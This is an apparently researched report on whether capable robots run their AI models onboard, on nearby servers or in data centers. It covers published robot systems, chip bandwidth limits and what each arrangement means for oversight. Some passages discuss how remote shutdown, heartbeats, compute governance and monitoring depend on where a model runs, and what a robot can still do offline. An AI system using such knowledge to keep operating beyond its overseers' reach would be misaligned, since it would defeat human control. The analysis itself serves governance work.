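# Will capable robots think onboard or in data centers, and why does it matter for oversight?

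## What does it mean for a robot to think onboard or in a data center?

Large neural networks now control a growing number of robots that once would have followed rules written by engineers for a single task. For example, a person says "clear the table", cameras supply pictures of the table, and a network computes how the arms should move. Running a trained network to get an output is called inference. Training is the earlier, separate process that produces the network's weights, a long list of learned numbers (also called "parameters", whose count is the usual measure of a model's size). Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and a fast enough computer can run the model. That computer may be in the robot's body, in a cupboard down the hall or in a data center in another country. Saying that a robot "thinks" in one of these places is shorthand for saying that inference happens there.

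A capable robot often thinks in more than one place, because it seldom runs just one network. *TWIRL #23* (Carr, 2026), a guide to inference for robotics, describes a stack of models working at different speeds. Ideally, reflexes would take 1 to 10 milliseconds, perception 30 to 100 milliseconds, and deliberation one to ten seconds or more. In principle, each model can run on its own computer.

### One instruction, from words to motors

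Table clearing is well studied. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company Physical Intelligence and two Californian universities, describes a system that puts dishes in one bin and trash in another while a person gives instructions and interrupts.

The top layer is the planning layer, the slow part that selects the next step. In Hi Robot, it is a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and outputs text. It turns the camera images and the person's request into a short command such as "grasp the cup". It runs again after one second or when the person speaks, whichever comes first. This layer determines whether a paper cup counts as trash and a reusable plastic one as a dish, and which object "leave it alone" refers to.

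The action layer turns the command into movement. It takes the command, fresh images and the current joint positions, and outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future movements from one run of the model. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a speed test of 18 openly released robot models, found chunks of 5 to 50 actions. Because of chunks, descriptions of the same robot can give two very different rates, one for runs of the model and one for movements. The two-armed machine in *FineVLA* (2026) receives 50 actions per run and carries out 30 a second, so one run covers about 1.7 seconds of motion. The arms get a new target 30 times a second even if the network runs less than once a second.

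A robot doesn't have to carry out the whole chunk before the model runs again. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calls the number of actions it does carry out the "execution horizon". A long horizon makes motion smoother and requires fewer runs of the model, but the robot reacts late if somebody moves the cup.

Below the action layer, motor control holds each joint to its target, and a robot with legs must also stay upright. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid in which one network sets targets for all the joints 200 times a second, and another network beneath it handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. The balance network has only 10 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than a typical planning model. When the humanoid lifts a stack of plates, its weight shifts immediately, and a planner that runs once a second would be too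 slow to correct for it.

These rates are typical, but they vary between systems. The planning model in Figure's *Helix*, the predecessor of Helix 02, ran 7 to 9 times a second. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, lists a slower system, MemER, whose planner runs about once a second and whose action model runs about twice a second. Some robots have no separate planner. A single network turns camera images directly into movements, so planning and action normally share a computer.

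Hi Robot also offers some evidence that robots are held back more by planning than by action. When an expert human typed the short commands in place of the planner, the action layer carried them out almost without fault, so most failures came from choosing the wrong step. A bigger planner might choose better, but it would be harder to fit in a robot. In Hi Robot's tests, though, a planner of about 3 billion parameters gave commands that matched the user's intent over 40% more often on average than those of GPT-4o, a far larger general model from OpenAI. GPT-4o had no training on the robot's own data and is by now an old model, so the result is better evidence for robot-specific training than for small planners.

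### Two kinds of robot model

Most models in the action layer are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model trained on web images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots, so that what it learned about cups from the web carries over to picking one up. Kadam and Parsa trace the term to RT-2, a 2023 model. Its largest version had 55 billion parameters and ran one to three times a second on a cloud service that the robot queried over a network. Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters.

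World action models need more computation. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduced NVIDIA's DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model that predicts video of the near future together with the actions that would produce it. The paper argues that the extra computation is worthwhile because VLAs inherit knowledge from still images, while video also shows how things move. A VLA may connect the word "shoelace" to the right object but fail to untie it if its robot data didn't include that motion. In the paper's tests, DreamZero made more than twice the progress of leading VLAs on new tasks and in new environments.

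World action models need a lot of computing power. DreamZero produces its video by denoising, which starts from random noise and refines it in repeated passes through the network, so a single action chunk can take several full passes. After the NVIDIA team had made it 38 times faster, it produced about seven chunks a second. In *Where Does a Robot Think*, an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026) report that this took two of NVIDIA's GB200 data-center processors, with roughly twenty times the computing power of a Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's best chip module for robots. The case for remote computing will get stronger if world action models become the standard, and weaker if VLAs keep up with them. Kadam and Parsa describe VLAs that also predict images of the future, so the distinction between the two is already blurring.

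### Three places, and one misleading word

Jiang and colleagues distinguish three places where a model can run. An onboard model runs on hardware inside the robot. An on-site server is a computer in the same building or nearby, which the robot reaches over a local network. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) proposes one such server for several factory robots, connected by Wi-Fi. A data center is a remote facility whose processors serve many robots or customers, and most of the literature calls it "the cloud".

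The layers can run in different places. Planning is the easiest to move because, as Chiam and colleagues explain, the action layer can keep working from the latest plan while it waits for the next one. The action model can also run remotely, as in *FineVLA*, where the robot got its action chunks from a remote server with eight processors. Balance and motor control stay in the body because their control loop runs hundreds of times a second, too fast to wait for a wireless round trip.

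"Edge" can refer to a computer aboard the robot or one near it. Xu and colleagues use it for a device aboard the robot. Liao (2026) does the same in *Three-tier humanoid robot architecture shift opens edge AI opportunities*, reporting that computing is moving from the cloud to the edge, and even into hands and feet. In *EcoVLA* (2026), the edge is a separate server with a desktop graphics card, and the robot is the "device". Jiang and colleagues use both senses in one sentence, with "edge GPUs" inside the robot and an "edge-server" near it. A claim that robots are "moving to the edge" may mean that they can work without any network, or that they depend on a separate computer nearby.

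The term "data center" can also be ambiguous. Chiam and colleagues argue for serving robots from data centers, but their test assumes a network round trip of 10 milliseconds, which they say puts the processor on the same premises as the robots. Their numbers therefore fit an on-site server better than a distant facility. This difference matters for oversight because a factory that owns its server may run the model without any cloud company knowing what the robots do.

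### Training stays in the data center

The heavy training of a capable robot model happens in data centers wherever the model later runs, so the dispute about where robots should think is about inference, or running the trained model. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's documentation of a VLA built to run on the robot itself, states that the company trained the model on TPUs, Google's own AI processors, which Google links into large clusters for such work. The company also trained its remote planning model on TPUs.

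Some lighter training happens outside data centers. Kadam and Parsa mention a half-billion-parameter VLA that trains in eight hours on one consumer graphics card, although it builds on a pretrained network. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that adapting Google DeepMind's onboard model to a new two-armed robot takes a few hours and typically fewer than 200 examples. The system in *Training in Deployment* (2026) also starts from a pretrained model, but keeps training it while the robot works, using its experience from the same session. So far, these methods change only the last part of training, and most of it still happens in data centers.

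### Three quantities that forecasts confuse

"Most robot thinking will happen in the cloud" could mean that most of the computing will be done off the robot, that most robots will use a remote model at all, or that robots will have no offline capability, meaning they will be helpless when their connection is cut. One of these claims can be true while the others are far from true.

In an imaginary fleet of 100 robots, each robot runs a small model onboard that keeps one Jetson Thor busy. Ten of the robots also call a remote world action model, which uses twenty Thors' worth of computing per robot. The fleet then uses 200 Thors' worth of computing remotely and 100 onboard, so two thirds of its computing happens off the robots, even though nine robots in ten never use a remote model.

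Counting the robots that use a remote model can overstate how much those models control. Boston Dynamics announced in April 2026 that models based on Google's Gemini, running on remote servers, now interpret the inspection pictures that its four-legged robot Spot takes of gauges, puddles and pallets. Every Spot with this service uses a remote model, but the service reads images and does not move the legs. What Spot does without a connection depends partly on its settings. Boston Dynamics' developer page *AutoReturn Service* says the robot can walk back by itself after losing contact with its operator, up to a distance the operator chooses, and warns that it may cover unexpected distances on its own.

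A hypothetical two-armed robot that clears tables in a canteen, based on published parts, shows how computing could be divided. While the robot is connected, a remote model like DreamZero generates its actions and a remote planner handles requests. Its onboard Thor holds a small VLA in reserve for working offline. Even if that VLA runs the whole time, about 95% of the computing (twenty parts in twenty-one) happens remotely. The remote share would be smaller in a leaner set-up like the one tested by Chiam and colleagues, where seven robots shared one processor with the power of about fourteen Thors. With two Thors' worth of remote computing and one Thor onboard, the canteen robot would still do about two-thirds of its computing remotely.

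If the network fails and the maker has designed for it, the small VLA takes over and the arms keep moving. Google DeepMind built its onboard model to work without a connection and rates it as competitive with its larger models on familiar tasks, though weaker on unfamiliar ones and on robots with many joints. Clearing the same tables every day is a very familiar task. The lost connection then doesn't limit how long the robot can keep working. A 2 kilowatt-hour battery, the size Chiam and colleagues give for a humanoid, would last five hours at a draw of 400 watts, and a robot on mains power would continue until someone stopped it. Broadly similar pairings are fairly common. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey, describes large models on servers working with compressed ones on the device.

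Hi Robot suggests what a robot loses when it is cut off from a remote planner. Without a planner, the paper's action model tended to revert to clearing everything, even when the user had asked for only the trash, and it did not react to corrections mid-task. If the canteen robot's planner was remote and its onboard VLA behaves the same way, cutting the connection leaves the arms working but removes the part that could respond to "leave it alone".

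Conversely, a robot could do all its computing onboard and still halt within a second of losing its link, if its maker required a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence makes the machine stop or fall back to a safe mode. A data-center bill would not show whether a robot keeps working or stops when it loses its link.

Three tools of oversight each depend on a different one of these quantities. Compute governance, which means overseeing AI through the chips and data centers it needs, covers more of a robot's operation when more of its computing happens off the robot, in facilities that a regulator can find. Remote shutdown, in which someone away from the robot stops it or withdraws its abilities, depends mainly on what the robot can still do offline. Monitoring depends on what data leaves the robot. A remote model needs that data to work, but an onboard model sends back only what its maker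 or operator chose to collect.

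## Where do today's robots run their models?

By late 2026, robot makers had not settled on where to run their models. Figure runs its models on the robot, Physical Intelligence and NVIDIA have demonstrated theirs on data-center processors, and Google DeepMind offers models for both onboard and data-center use. 1X's home humanoid, NEO, relies on remote human operators, which is a different kind of dependence from relying on remote computing.

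### Models inside the robot

Figure has made the clearest commercial commitment to onboard computing. According to Figure's product listing, the first Helix model runs entirely on low-power graphics processors in the robot, without needing a cloud connection. Chiam and colleagues reported in September 2026 that the company still runs Helix entirely onboard.

Figure's own announcement of Helix 02 is less explicit about where the networks run. It names no chip, and its phrase "entirely from onboard sensors" refers only to the source of the camera images. The older Figure 02 robot carried a second NVIDIA module that roughly tripled its inference performance, according to NVIDIA's *Figure Unveils Next-Gen Conversational Humanoid Robot With 3x AI Computing*, but Helix 02 runs on a newer robot.

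The main evidence for Helix 02 is a video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher. The task takes four minutes and 61 actions, and Figure says nobody intervened. Figure gives no success rate, so the video shows that the robot can do the task but not how reliably. If all three layers are onboard, the robot should be able to do the same task with its network connection off, but Figure reports no such test in its announcement.

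Apple's researchers have published better evidence, because they counted their failures. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (Hu, Abuduweili et al., 2026) describes HALO, a system they tested on the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree. The robot carried its factory-fitted Jetson Orin NX, a chip module from the generation before Thor, plus a Mac mini. A ready-made vision-language model chose the next step every two seconds, a second model produced about three motion plans a second, and a third network tracked the plan 50 times a second. HALO succeeded in 91% of 360 trials across six homes that were new to it. Its skills included sitting on chairs, crawling under tables and pushing boxes. None of these needs skilled fingers, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that do, such as loading dishwashers.

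In a second project, *Humanoid Mobility via Attention-based Contacts* (2026), a G1 ran its mapping and movement control together on an onboard Jetson Orin, with no outside computer. Both projects show what researchers can run on a G1, but not what Unitree's own software does on the robots it sells.

Chiam and colleagues expect smaller builders such as Dyna and Sunday to start with models that fit on a Jetson or a consumer graphics card, because their first robots work in narrow, controllable settings.

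### Models on a server

Physical Intelligence's current model is a VLA of about 5 billion parameters. The company's paper *π0.7* (2026) reports that the planner and the action model use a single H100, an NVIDIA data-center processor that Chiam and colleagues place off the robot. The action model takes 38 milliseconds per run in its simplest form, and as much as 127 milliseconds when it also processes past camera frames and "subgoal images", which are generated pictures of how the scene should look after the next step.

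Generating those pictures takes far more hardware than running the robot model. A separate 14-billion-parameter model generates them on four H100s, taking 1.25 seconds each time, while the arms keep moving. So the common description of π0.7 as running on one H100 applies only to the version without generated pictures.

NVIDIA's DreamZero depends even more heavily on big processors. Before optimization, Ye and colleagues needed 5.7 seconds on one processor to compute 1.6 seconds of motion, so the robot would have spent most of its time waiting. The 38-fold speed-up mentioned earlier cut this to 150 milliseconds, partly by reducing the denoising passes from 16 to one. This fast version completed 74% of a table-clearing task on average. A version with four passes took 350 milliseconds and completed 83%. With ten trials each, the difference is within the margin of error.

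One of the robots in those tests was the AgiBot G1, a mobile two-armed machine from another Chinese maker. The same robot could run a small model onboard, so knowing which robot a factory has bought isn't enough to tell where its model runs.

If the connection failed, either system could finish only the action chunk it already had. That chunk lasts at most 1.6 seconds for DreamZero on this robot, and about one second for π0.7 on most of Physical Intelligence's machines. Both are laboratory systems, and a commercial version would presumably have a fallback.

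The products on sale use servers for easier work. Boston Dynamics' Spot sends inspection pictures to remote models. Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot without limbs from the AI company Hugging Face, uses a server for conversation. In *Testing Reachy Mini*, Geerling found that its conversation app connected to OpenAI's servers immediately, without asking for consent. The owner can run the conversation on local hardware instead, using a guide described in *Reachy Mini Desktop Robot Gets All-local, Conversational AI* (Papp, 2026). The default setting therefore determines whether a robot like this depends on a data center, unless the owner changes it.

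### Google DeepMind's two lines

Google DeepMind started with a split design. In *Gemini Robotics* (March 2025), the main part of the VLA ran in the cloud, and a small decoder on the robot turned its output into movements. The researchers cut the cloud part's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. The full path from camera image to action chunk took about 250 milliseconds.

A version that needed no network followed three months later. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, compared it with the larger model. In tests with unfamiliar scenes, instructions and movements, the onboard model succeeded about 52% to 74% of the time, depending on the category, and the larger one 60% to 75%. The gap was wider after both had trained on fewer than 100 examples of a new task, with the onboard model succeeding about 68% of the time and the larger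 one about 80%. Parada recommended the larger model to developers who wanted the best results on harder tasks.

Version 2, released in July 2026, is much better at learning to control new robots. On the SO101 robot, with the most training data tested, it succeeded 53% of the time, against 7% for version 1. On the Dexmate, the figures were 76% and 33%. However, Google DeepMind's model card gives figures only for the comparison with version 1 and describes the gap to the larger model without numbers. The larger model has also advanced and now controls whole humanoids, while the onboard model is for two-armed robots. Google's published results therefore show that onboard models are improving quickly, but they don't show that these models are catching up with the larger one.

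Google restricted the first version to "trusted testers", according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025), and the company's product page lists the same restriction for version 2.

The family's remote models are only partly documented. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, builds on the general model Gemini 3.5 Flash and is available to developers through Google's AI Studio service. In the 2026 announcement, Parada doesn't say where the main VLA, Gemini Robotics 2, runs, but the first version's design and the existence of a separate onboard model suggest that it runs on a server.

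Google's safety advice suggests that the onboard model may not be self-sufficient. In 2025, Parada wrote that the company handled "semantic safety", such as recognizing a dangerous request, through its Live API, an interface to Gemini models on Google's servers. In the 2026 card, Google recommends pairing the onboard VLA with an embodied reasoning model for the same purpose. One such model, ER 2, can also stop a robot when a person comes too close. If a maker runs ER 2 remotely with no local substitute, a robot that loses its connection would keep its manual skills but lose the model that checks whether using them is safe. Low-level controllers that prevent collisions could still work onboard.

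### Human operators as a remote dependence

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot from elsewhere while watching through its cameras. The most prominent case is 1X's NEO. In July, the Polish report *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) said NEO would reach American homes in late 2026 for $20,000 or $499 a month. At first it would not be fully autonomous, and operators would steer it. In October, the Russian article *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) described NEO as already on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) credits NEO with sophisticated hands but says it still needs reliable autonomy for everyday chores.

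Devanthro, which makes a home robot called Robody, says an operator in Shenzhen has controlled one in Munich live from more than 9,000 kilometers away.

To a bystander, a robot controlled by a remote model looks much like one controlled by a remote person. In both cases the robot sends out video, receives commands, and loses its guidance when the link fails. In a test reported in Physical Intelligence's paper, ten of the company's most experienced operators folded shirts with a pair of robot arms they had never used for that task, and succeeded 80.6% of the time. The company's model π0.7, which also had no folding data from those arms, succeeded 80% of the time. An onlooker might not notice if the company replaced the operator with the model for that task.

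The two cases differ a great deal for oversight. A fleet steered by people needs workers and video links but few AI chips, so compute governance would barely apply to it. It also lets a stranger see inside the home, which is why Mielnik raises privacy. But a maker that has already built the video link and remote controls could later have a model in a data center steer the robot instead, with little change to the robot itself.

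π0.7 can take its step-by-step instructions from a learned planner or a human coach, so a robot running it may move its arms autonomously while a person decides what it does next.

Robot makers' videos often don't make clear whether the robot is acting autonomously or a person is controlling it. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a small commentary site, checked ten popular robot videos on 28 October. Figure stated that the robot was acting autonomously in three of them. One from AgiBot had partial labels, five from Unitree, UBTECH and Boston Dynamics had no label either way, and the site could not check the one from 1X. A missing label isn't evidence of a hidden operator, and Unitree labels some of its other posts.

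### The arrangements side by side

In the table, "not stated" means that the maker's main announcement or model card does not include the information. "Unknown" means that there is no reliable evidence, and Tesla's Optimus and Agility's Digit have no row for the same reason. Neither label shows that a company is keeping the information secret.

| System | What runs where | Chip | What should still work offline | Evidence |
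|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure, Helix 02 | All layers onboard, according to Chiam and colleagues | Not stated | Everything, though Figure reports no test | Company demonstration |
| Unitree G1 with Apple's HALO | All layers onboard | Jetson Orin NX and a Mac mini | All the skills shown | Laboratory system, tested in six homes |
| Unitree G1, Unitree's own software | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Robot on sale |
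| Physical Intelligence, π0.7 | Planner and action model off the robot | One H100, plus four for subgoal images | The rest of a chunk, about one second | Laboratory demonstration |
| NVIDIA, DreamZero on an AgiBot G1 | Action model off the robot | Two GB200s | The rest of a chunk, up to 1.6 seconds | Laboratory demonstration |
| AgiBot, its own software | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Company video, partly labeled |
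| Google, Gemini Robotics 2 with ER 2 | Planner remote, main VLA not stated | Not stated | Unknown | Planner available to developers, VLA to early partners |
| Google, On-Device 2 | Action model onboard | Not stated | Familiar two-armed tasks | Trusted testers only |
| 1X, NEO | Human operator remote, models unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Product on sale |
| Hugging Face, Reachy Mini | Conversation remote by default | Raspberry Pi in the wireless version | Conversation, if the owner sets it up locally | Product on sale |

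None of the robots in this table that are on general sale is known to use a large remote model to move its limbs. The confirmed cases of such control come from laboratories, while the products send speech off the device or rely on a person. The sample is small and favors companies that publish technical details.

### Why demonstrations mislead in both directions

Demonstrations of onboard models make robots look closer to independence than they are. The maker chooses the task and the room, and usually shows a run that worked. IEEE Spectrum's *Hello Robot Sets the Standard for Practical, Safe Home Robots* (2026) criticizes the "improbably clean kitchens" in humanoid videos and argues that legged humanoids aren't ready for commercial use at scale, let alone for homes. A model that can handle a tidy kitchen may need help from a larger model or a person in a messy kitchen. HALO's trials in unfamiliar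 homes partly answer this criticism, though for simpler skills.

Laboratory demonstrations of remote models can make data centers look more necessary than they are. A research team that already has H100s has little reason to fit its model onto a robot's chip before it knows whether the model works. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds, about twice its slowest reported run on an H100, so a somewhat slower computer might also work. DreamZero has much less time to spare, but Ye and colleagues suggest that a smaller video model could eventually run on a lightweight device near or inside the robot, if it generalizes as well as the large one. In their tests so far, a 5-billion-parameter version did not generalize as well. It averaged 21% progress on easy pick-and-place tasks, compared with 50% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

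## How large a model can a robot carry?

A Jetson Thor has 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory, enough to store about 250 billion parameters in a compressed format. Running a model that large at a useful speed is much harder, because the chip has to read the weights from memory again for every pass through the network. The usual limit is therefore memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read each second. On a Thor, a typical robot model that must produce new actions ten times a second can have about ten billion parameters. A planner that only writes a short command every second or two can be several times larger.

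### The roofline rule

Each operation in a network takes the longer of two times: the time to do the arithmetic and the time to read the data from memory. Engineers call this the roofline rule:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes ÷ bytes per second)

Thor can read 273 GB from memory each second. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, a model with 5 billion parameters occupies 5 GB, so Thor can read it at most about 54 times a second, or once every 18 milliseconds. Each parameter is used in about two operations per token (a small piece of text or image), so one token needs about 10 billion operations. NVIDIA rates Thor at 517 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At that rate, the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.02 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for the rest of the 18 milliseconds.

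The arithmetic time gets closer to the time spent reading weights when the model processes many tokens in one pass, because the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. Three camera images and a short instruction come to about 800 tokens in a typical robot model. The arithmetic for those tokens takes about 15 milliseconds, nearly as long as reading the weights.

A model with 100 billion parameters at 4 bits occupies 50 GB, so Thor can read it only about 5 times a second. A language model normally writes one token per read, so a ten-token command such as "put the paper cup in the left bin" would take about two seconds, which may be acceptable for a planner. If the model first reasoned for 200 tokens, the robot would wait another 40 seconds.

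A sparse model loosens this limit, because it sends each token through only some of its weights. If a 100-billion-parameter model uses 10 billion per token, Thor reads 5 GB per pass instead of 50 and can again run about 54 passes a second. The robot still needs 50 GB of memory, since the next token may use different weights.

In practice, sparsity increases speed less than the parameter counts suggest. On Thor, NVIDIA measured 226 tokens a second for a sparse Qwen model that has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token, and 79 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that uses all of its weights. The sparse model was about three times as fast, although it uses about a tenth as many parameters per token. One likely reason is that the test served up to eight requests at once, and different requests use different weights. Camera images should have a similar effect, because the hundreds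 of image tokens in a single pass will together use most of the model. Sparsity therefore probably helps a planner that writes text more than it helps an action model that mostly processes images.

### What the rule predicts for robot models

Jiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, built a calculator called VLA-Perf that applies the roofline rule to every operation in a robot model and adds up the times. For a model on a server, it also adds a fixed network delay and the time to send the data. They started with π0, an early VLA from Physical Intelligence, set up with three camera inputs and 16-bit weights. It has 2.7 billion parameters: 0.4 billion for encoding images, 2 billion for a language model and 0.3 billion for generating actions.

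On Thor, one run of π0 takes 52.6 milliseconds by this calculation. The action part is the smallest, but it accounts for half of that time because it refines each chunk in ten steps, and Thor has to read its weights again for every step.

The team checked the calculator against a version of π0 that other researchers had tuned for the RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. With three cameras, VLA-Perf predicted 30.4 milliseconds and the real program took 36.8. Across tests with one, two and three cameras, the real program reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed. The paper has no such check for Thor. It assumes that chip can perform 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while Xu and colleagues list 258 trillion. The difference probably matters little, because memory bandwidth would still limit the speed of all three parts of π0 at the lower figure.

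Jiang and colleagues then calculated how many times per second larger versions of the design would run. The table gives their results for Thor, the RTX 4090 and the B100, a data-center processor.

| Model size | Jetson Thor | RTX 4090 | B100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion (π0) | 19.0 | 32.2 | 314.4 |
| 9.1 billion | 3.9 | 8.0 | 73.6 |
| 16.7 billion | 2.1 | Does not fit | 39.7 |
| 81.3 billion | Does not fit | Does not fit | 9.6 |

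The authors treat ten runs a second as acceptable, and on Thor only π0 itself runs that fast. The B100 almost reaches that speed with a model thirty times larger, mainly because it reads memory about thirty times as fast as Thor does.

These numbers are upper bounds on speed. They do not measure task success, and the three larger models exist only as specifications, so the table can't show whether a robot would gain anything from an 81-billion-parameter model.

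The table also understates what Thor can run, because it assumes 16-bit weights. At 4 bits, the largest model would shrink from about 163 GB to 41 GB and fit in Thor's memory. Thor would read about 93 GB per run, including the ten passes through the model's action part, which allows at most three runs a second. For the 16.7-billion-parameter model, it would read about 21 GB per run, which allows at most 13 a second. Real software would be slower in both cases, which is why the estimate is around ten billion parameters.

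Using information from earlier moments also takes bandwidth. π0 acts only on its current camera images. Adding 100 earlier moments reduced Thor's calculated rate from 19 runs a second to 8, and adding 1,000 reduced it to 1.3. The B100's calculated rate with 1,000 was still almost 12.

A server is often faster than an onboard computer, even with the network delay. Jiang and colleagues calculated that π0 would take 27.8 milliseconds on a B100 reached over 5G, about half of the 52.6 on Thor. Over the newest Wi-Fi, the total was 8.4 milliseconds. Thor was faster when the connection was poor, since a B100 took 73 milliseconds over 4G, and 273 if it was also in a distant data center. These figures all assume a constant delay and a connection that never drops.

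Splitting one model between the robot and a server was slower than running everything on the server in every case, and slower than running everything onboard except over a very fast cable. The image and language parts ran on a B100 in the server and the action part ran on Thor in the robot. The server has to send the robot a large block of intermediate results before the action part can start, which takes 44 milliseconds over the newest Wi-Fi and 258 over 5G. This result doesn't apply to a separate planner that sends the robot a short text command, because the planner has almost nothing to transmit.

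### What happens on real chips

Ordinary software runs much more slowly than these bounds. *EagleVLA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first circulated as *Jetson-PI*) reports that one run of π0 on a Thor took 448 milliseconds with standard PyTorch code, more than eight times the calculated figure. π0's successor, π0.5, took 458 milliseconds on Thor and 1,421 on the older Orin. A robot running π0.5 on an Orin would thus get new instructions for its arms every 1.4 seconds.

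The team then wrote software that prepares the sequence of chip operations once, reuses it, and keeps intermediate results in the graphics processor's memory. This cut a full run of π0.5 to 271 milliseconds on Orin and 133 on Thor without changing what the model computes. They also added a small network of 40 million parameters that predicts how the scene will change as the robot carries out its current movements. When the prediction has high confidence, the robot skips the image and language parts of π0.5 and runs only the action part.

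With both changes, Orin produced new actions 10.3 times a second, up from 0.7. Many of those actions were based on a predicted scene, and a complete run from new camera images still takes 271 milliseconds. In a small trial with a different model, a robot using this method on an Orin folded clothes about as well as a robot using an RTX 4090.

The number of passes a model needs can affect its speed more than its size does. In VLA-HWBench, Xu and colleagues found that the 18 models they tested took from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds per run on Thor with the released software. Parameter count explained at most 15% of the variation in run time on either Thor or an AMD chip. The slowest model, VLA-0, has 3.8 billion parameters and writes its actions as decimal digits, which takes 208 tokens and therefore 208 passes. OpenVLA-OFT is twice as large but took only 250 milliseconds because it produces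 a whole action chunk in one pass.

The benchmark results don't contradict VLA-Perf. The benchmarked models all had 8 billion parameters or fewer and differed in design, whereas Jiang and colleagues made a single design thirty times larger. A robot maker with a slow 4-billion-parameter model may gain more from changing how the model generates actions than from shrinking it, but no change of that kind would make an 81-billion-parameter model as fast as a small one.

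Xu and colleagues also measured how much tuned software speeds up models on Thor. Software that merges many small operations into a few large ones and stores the weights at 4 and 8 bits cut π0.5's latency from 318 milliseconds to 44. The latency of NVIDIA's own robot model, GR00T N1.7, fell from 119 milliseconds to 46. At 44 milliseconds, a small onboard model is close enough to the 28 calculated for a B100 over 5G that the quality of the connection could determine which is faster. However, such tuned software existed for only two of the 18 models, and only for NVIDIA's chip.

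Memory speed eventually limits how much tuning can help. In the optimized models, each step of action generation took only 1.6 to 1.8 times as long as reading its weights at full memory speed, so better software can save little more time there. Other stages could still be made faster. For GR00T N1.7, 39% of the remaining time went to preparing images and text on the CPU before the network started.

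Chips from other companies can have less obvious limits. In a guide for Qualcomm's robot boards, Mouro (2026) describes compressing π0.5 to 2.9 GB and trying to load it on a board with 34 GB of free memory. The model didn't fit, because each of the board's two AI processors could address only part of that memory. Dividing the model between the two processors let it produce a chunk of 50 actions in about 1.1 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds when a single processor had to keep swapping parts of the model in and out. The compressed model still completed 86 of 100 simulated tasks.

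### Power and heat

Thor draws between 40 and 130 watts, depending on its settings. The humanoid in the earlier example draws 400 watts from a 2 kilowatt-hour battery, and a Thor at full power would account for about a third of that draw. Replacing it with an RTX 4090, which draws up to 450 watts, would raise the total to 720 watts and cut the working time from five hours to under three. These figures use maximum ratings, and a real robot's consumption depends on how hard its computer and motors are working.

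Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which has to escape from the robot's closed body, where the motors are also warm. A maker can reduce the heat by limiting the chip's power, but this slows the model. When Yang and colleagues lowered an Orin's power from 50 watts to 30, the time for a run of π0.5 rose from 1.4 seconds to 2.3.

*Enabling the Robotic Revolution* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that smooth, responsive humanoid hands need substantially more arithmetic, bandwidth and power efficiency than current systems provide. Three of its four authors also worked on VLA-Perf, so it is not independent confirmation of that work. The problem is specific to robots that carry their own battery. An industrial arm bolted to the floor can use a 450-watt card in a cabinet beside it, where weight and cooling hardly matter.

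### Ten years of robot chips

Carr compares Thor with the Jetson TX1 of 2015 and finds that arithmetic speed rose 2,070-fold while bandwidth rose only 10.7-fold. The bandwidth comparison is sound, because Thor's bandwidth is 273 GB a second and Electronic Design's *Module Delivers Supercomputer Performance* gives the TX1's as 25.6 GB a second.

The arithmetic comparison mixes number formats. NVIDIA rated the TX1 at about 1 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. It rated Thor at 2,070 trillion on 4-bit numbers, assuming that half of the weights are zeros in a regular pattern, so that the chip can skip them. Without that assumption, Thor's figure falls to 1,035 trillion. It halves again at 8 bits and once more at 16, to about 258 trillion. Compared at 16 bits, arithmetic speed rose about 250 times, still far more than bandwidth did.

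Smaller number formats do help with bandwidth, however. A chip can read four 4-bit weights in the time it takes to read one 16-bit weight. Thor can therefore read about 43 times as many 4-bit weights per second as the TX1 could read 16-bit weights, though this gain is useful only if the model still works well at 4 bits.

Part of the growth in bandwidth came from using more power. The TX1 drew at most 15 watts and Thor draws up to 130, so bandwidth per watt at full power rose only from 1.7 to 2.1 GB a second. But NVIDIA plans to sell a smaller Thor module, the T3000, from early 2027 with the same 273 GB a second at roughly half the power.

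Bandwidth growth has also slowed recently. NVIDIA's *Jetson TX2 Module* lists 59.7 GB a second, more than double the TX1's bandwidth, and Orin reached about 205. Thor raised that by only a third, although NVIDIA advertises up to 7.5 times as much AI arithmetic, and the T3000 has no more bandwidth than Thor. NVIDIA says the T3000 runs language and robot models about as fast as the full Thor with less than half of its 4-bit arithmetic, which is good evidence that the extra arithmetic did little to speed up those models.

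Faster memory already exists in other small computers. According to Wccftech, NVIDIA's RTX Spark chip for laptops and desktops reaches 600 GB a second. A robot module with the same memory could run a model more than twice as large at the same speed, if makers were willing to pay for it.

### Shrinking a model to fit

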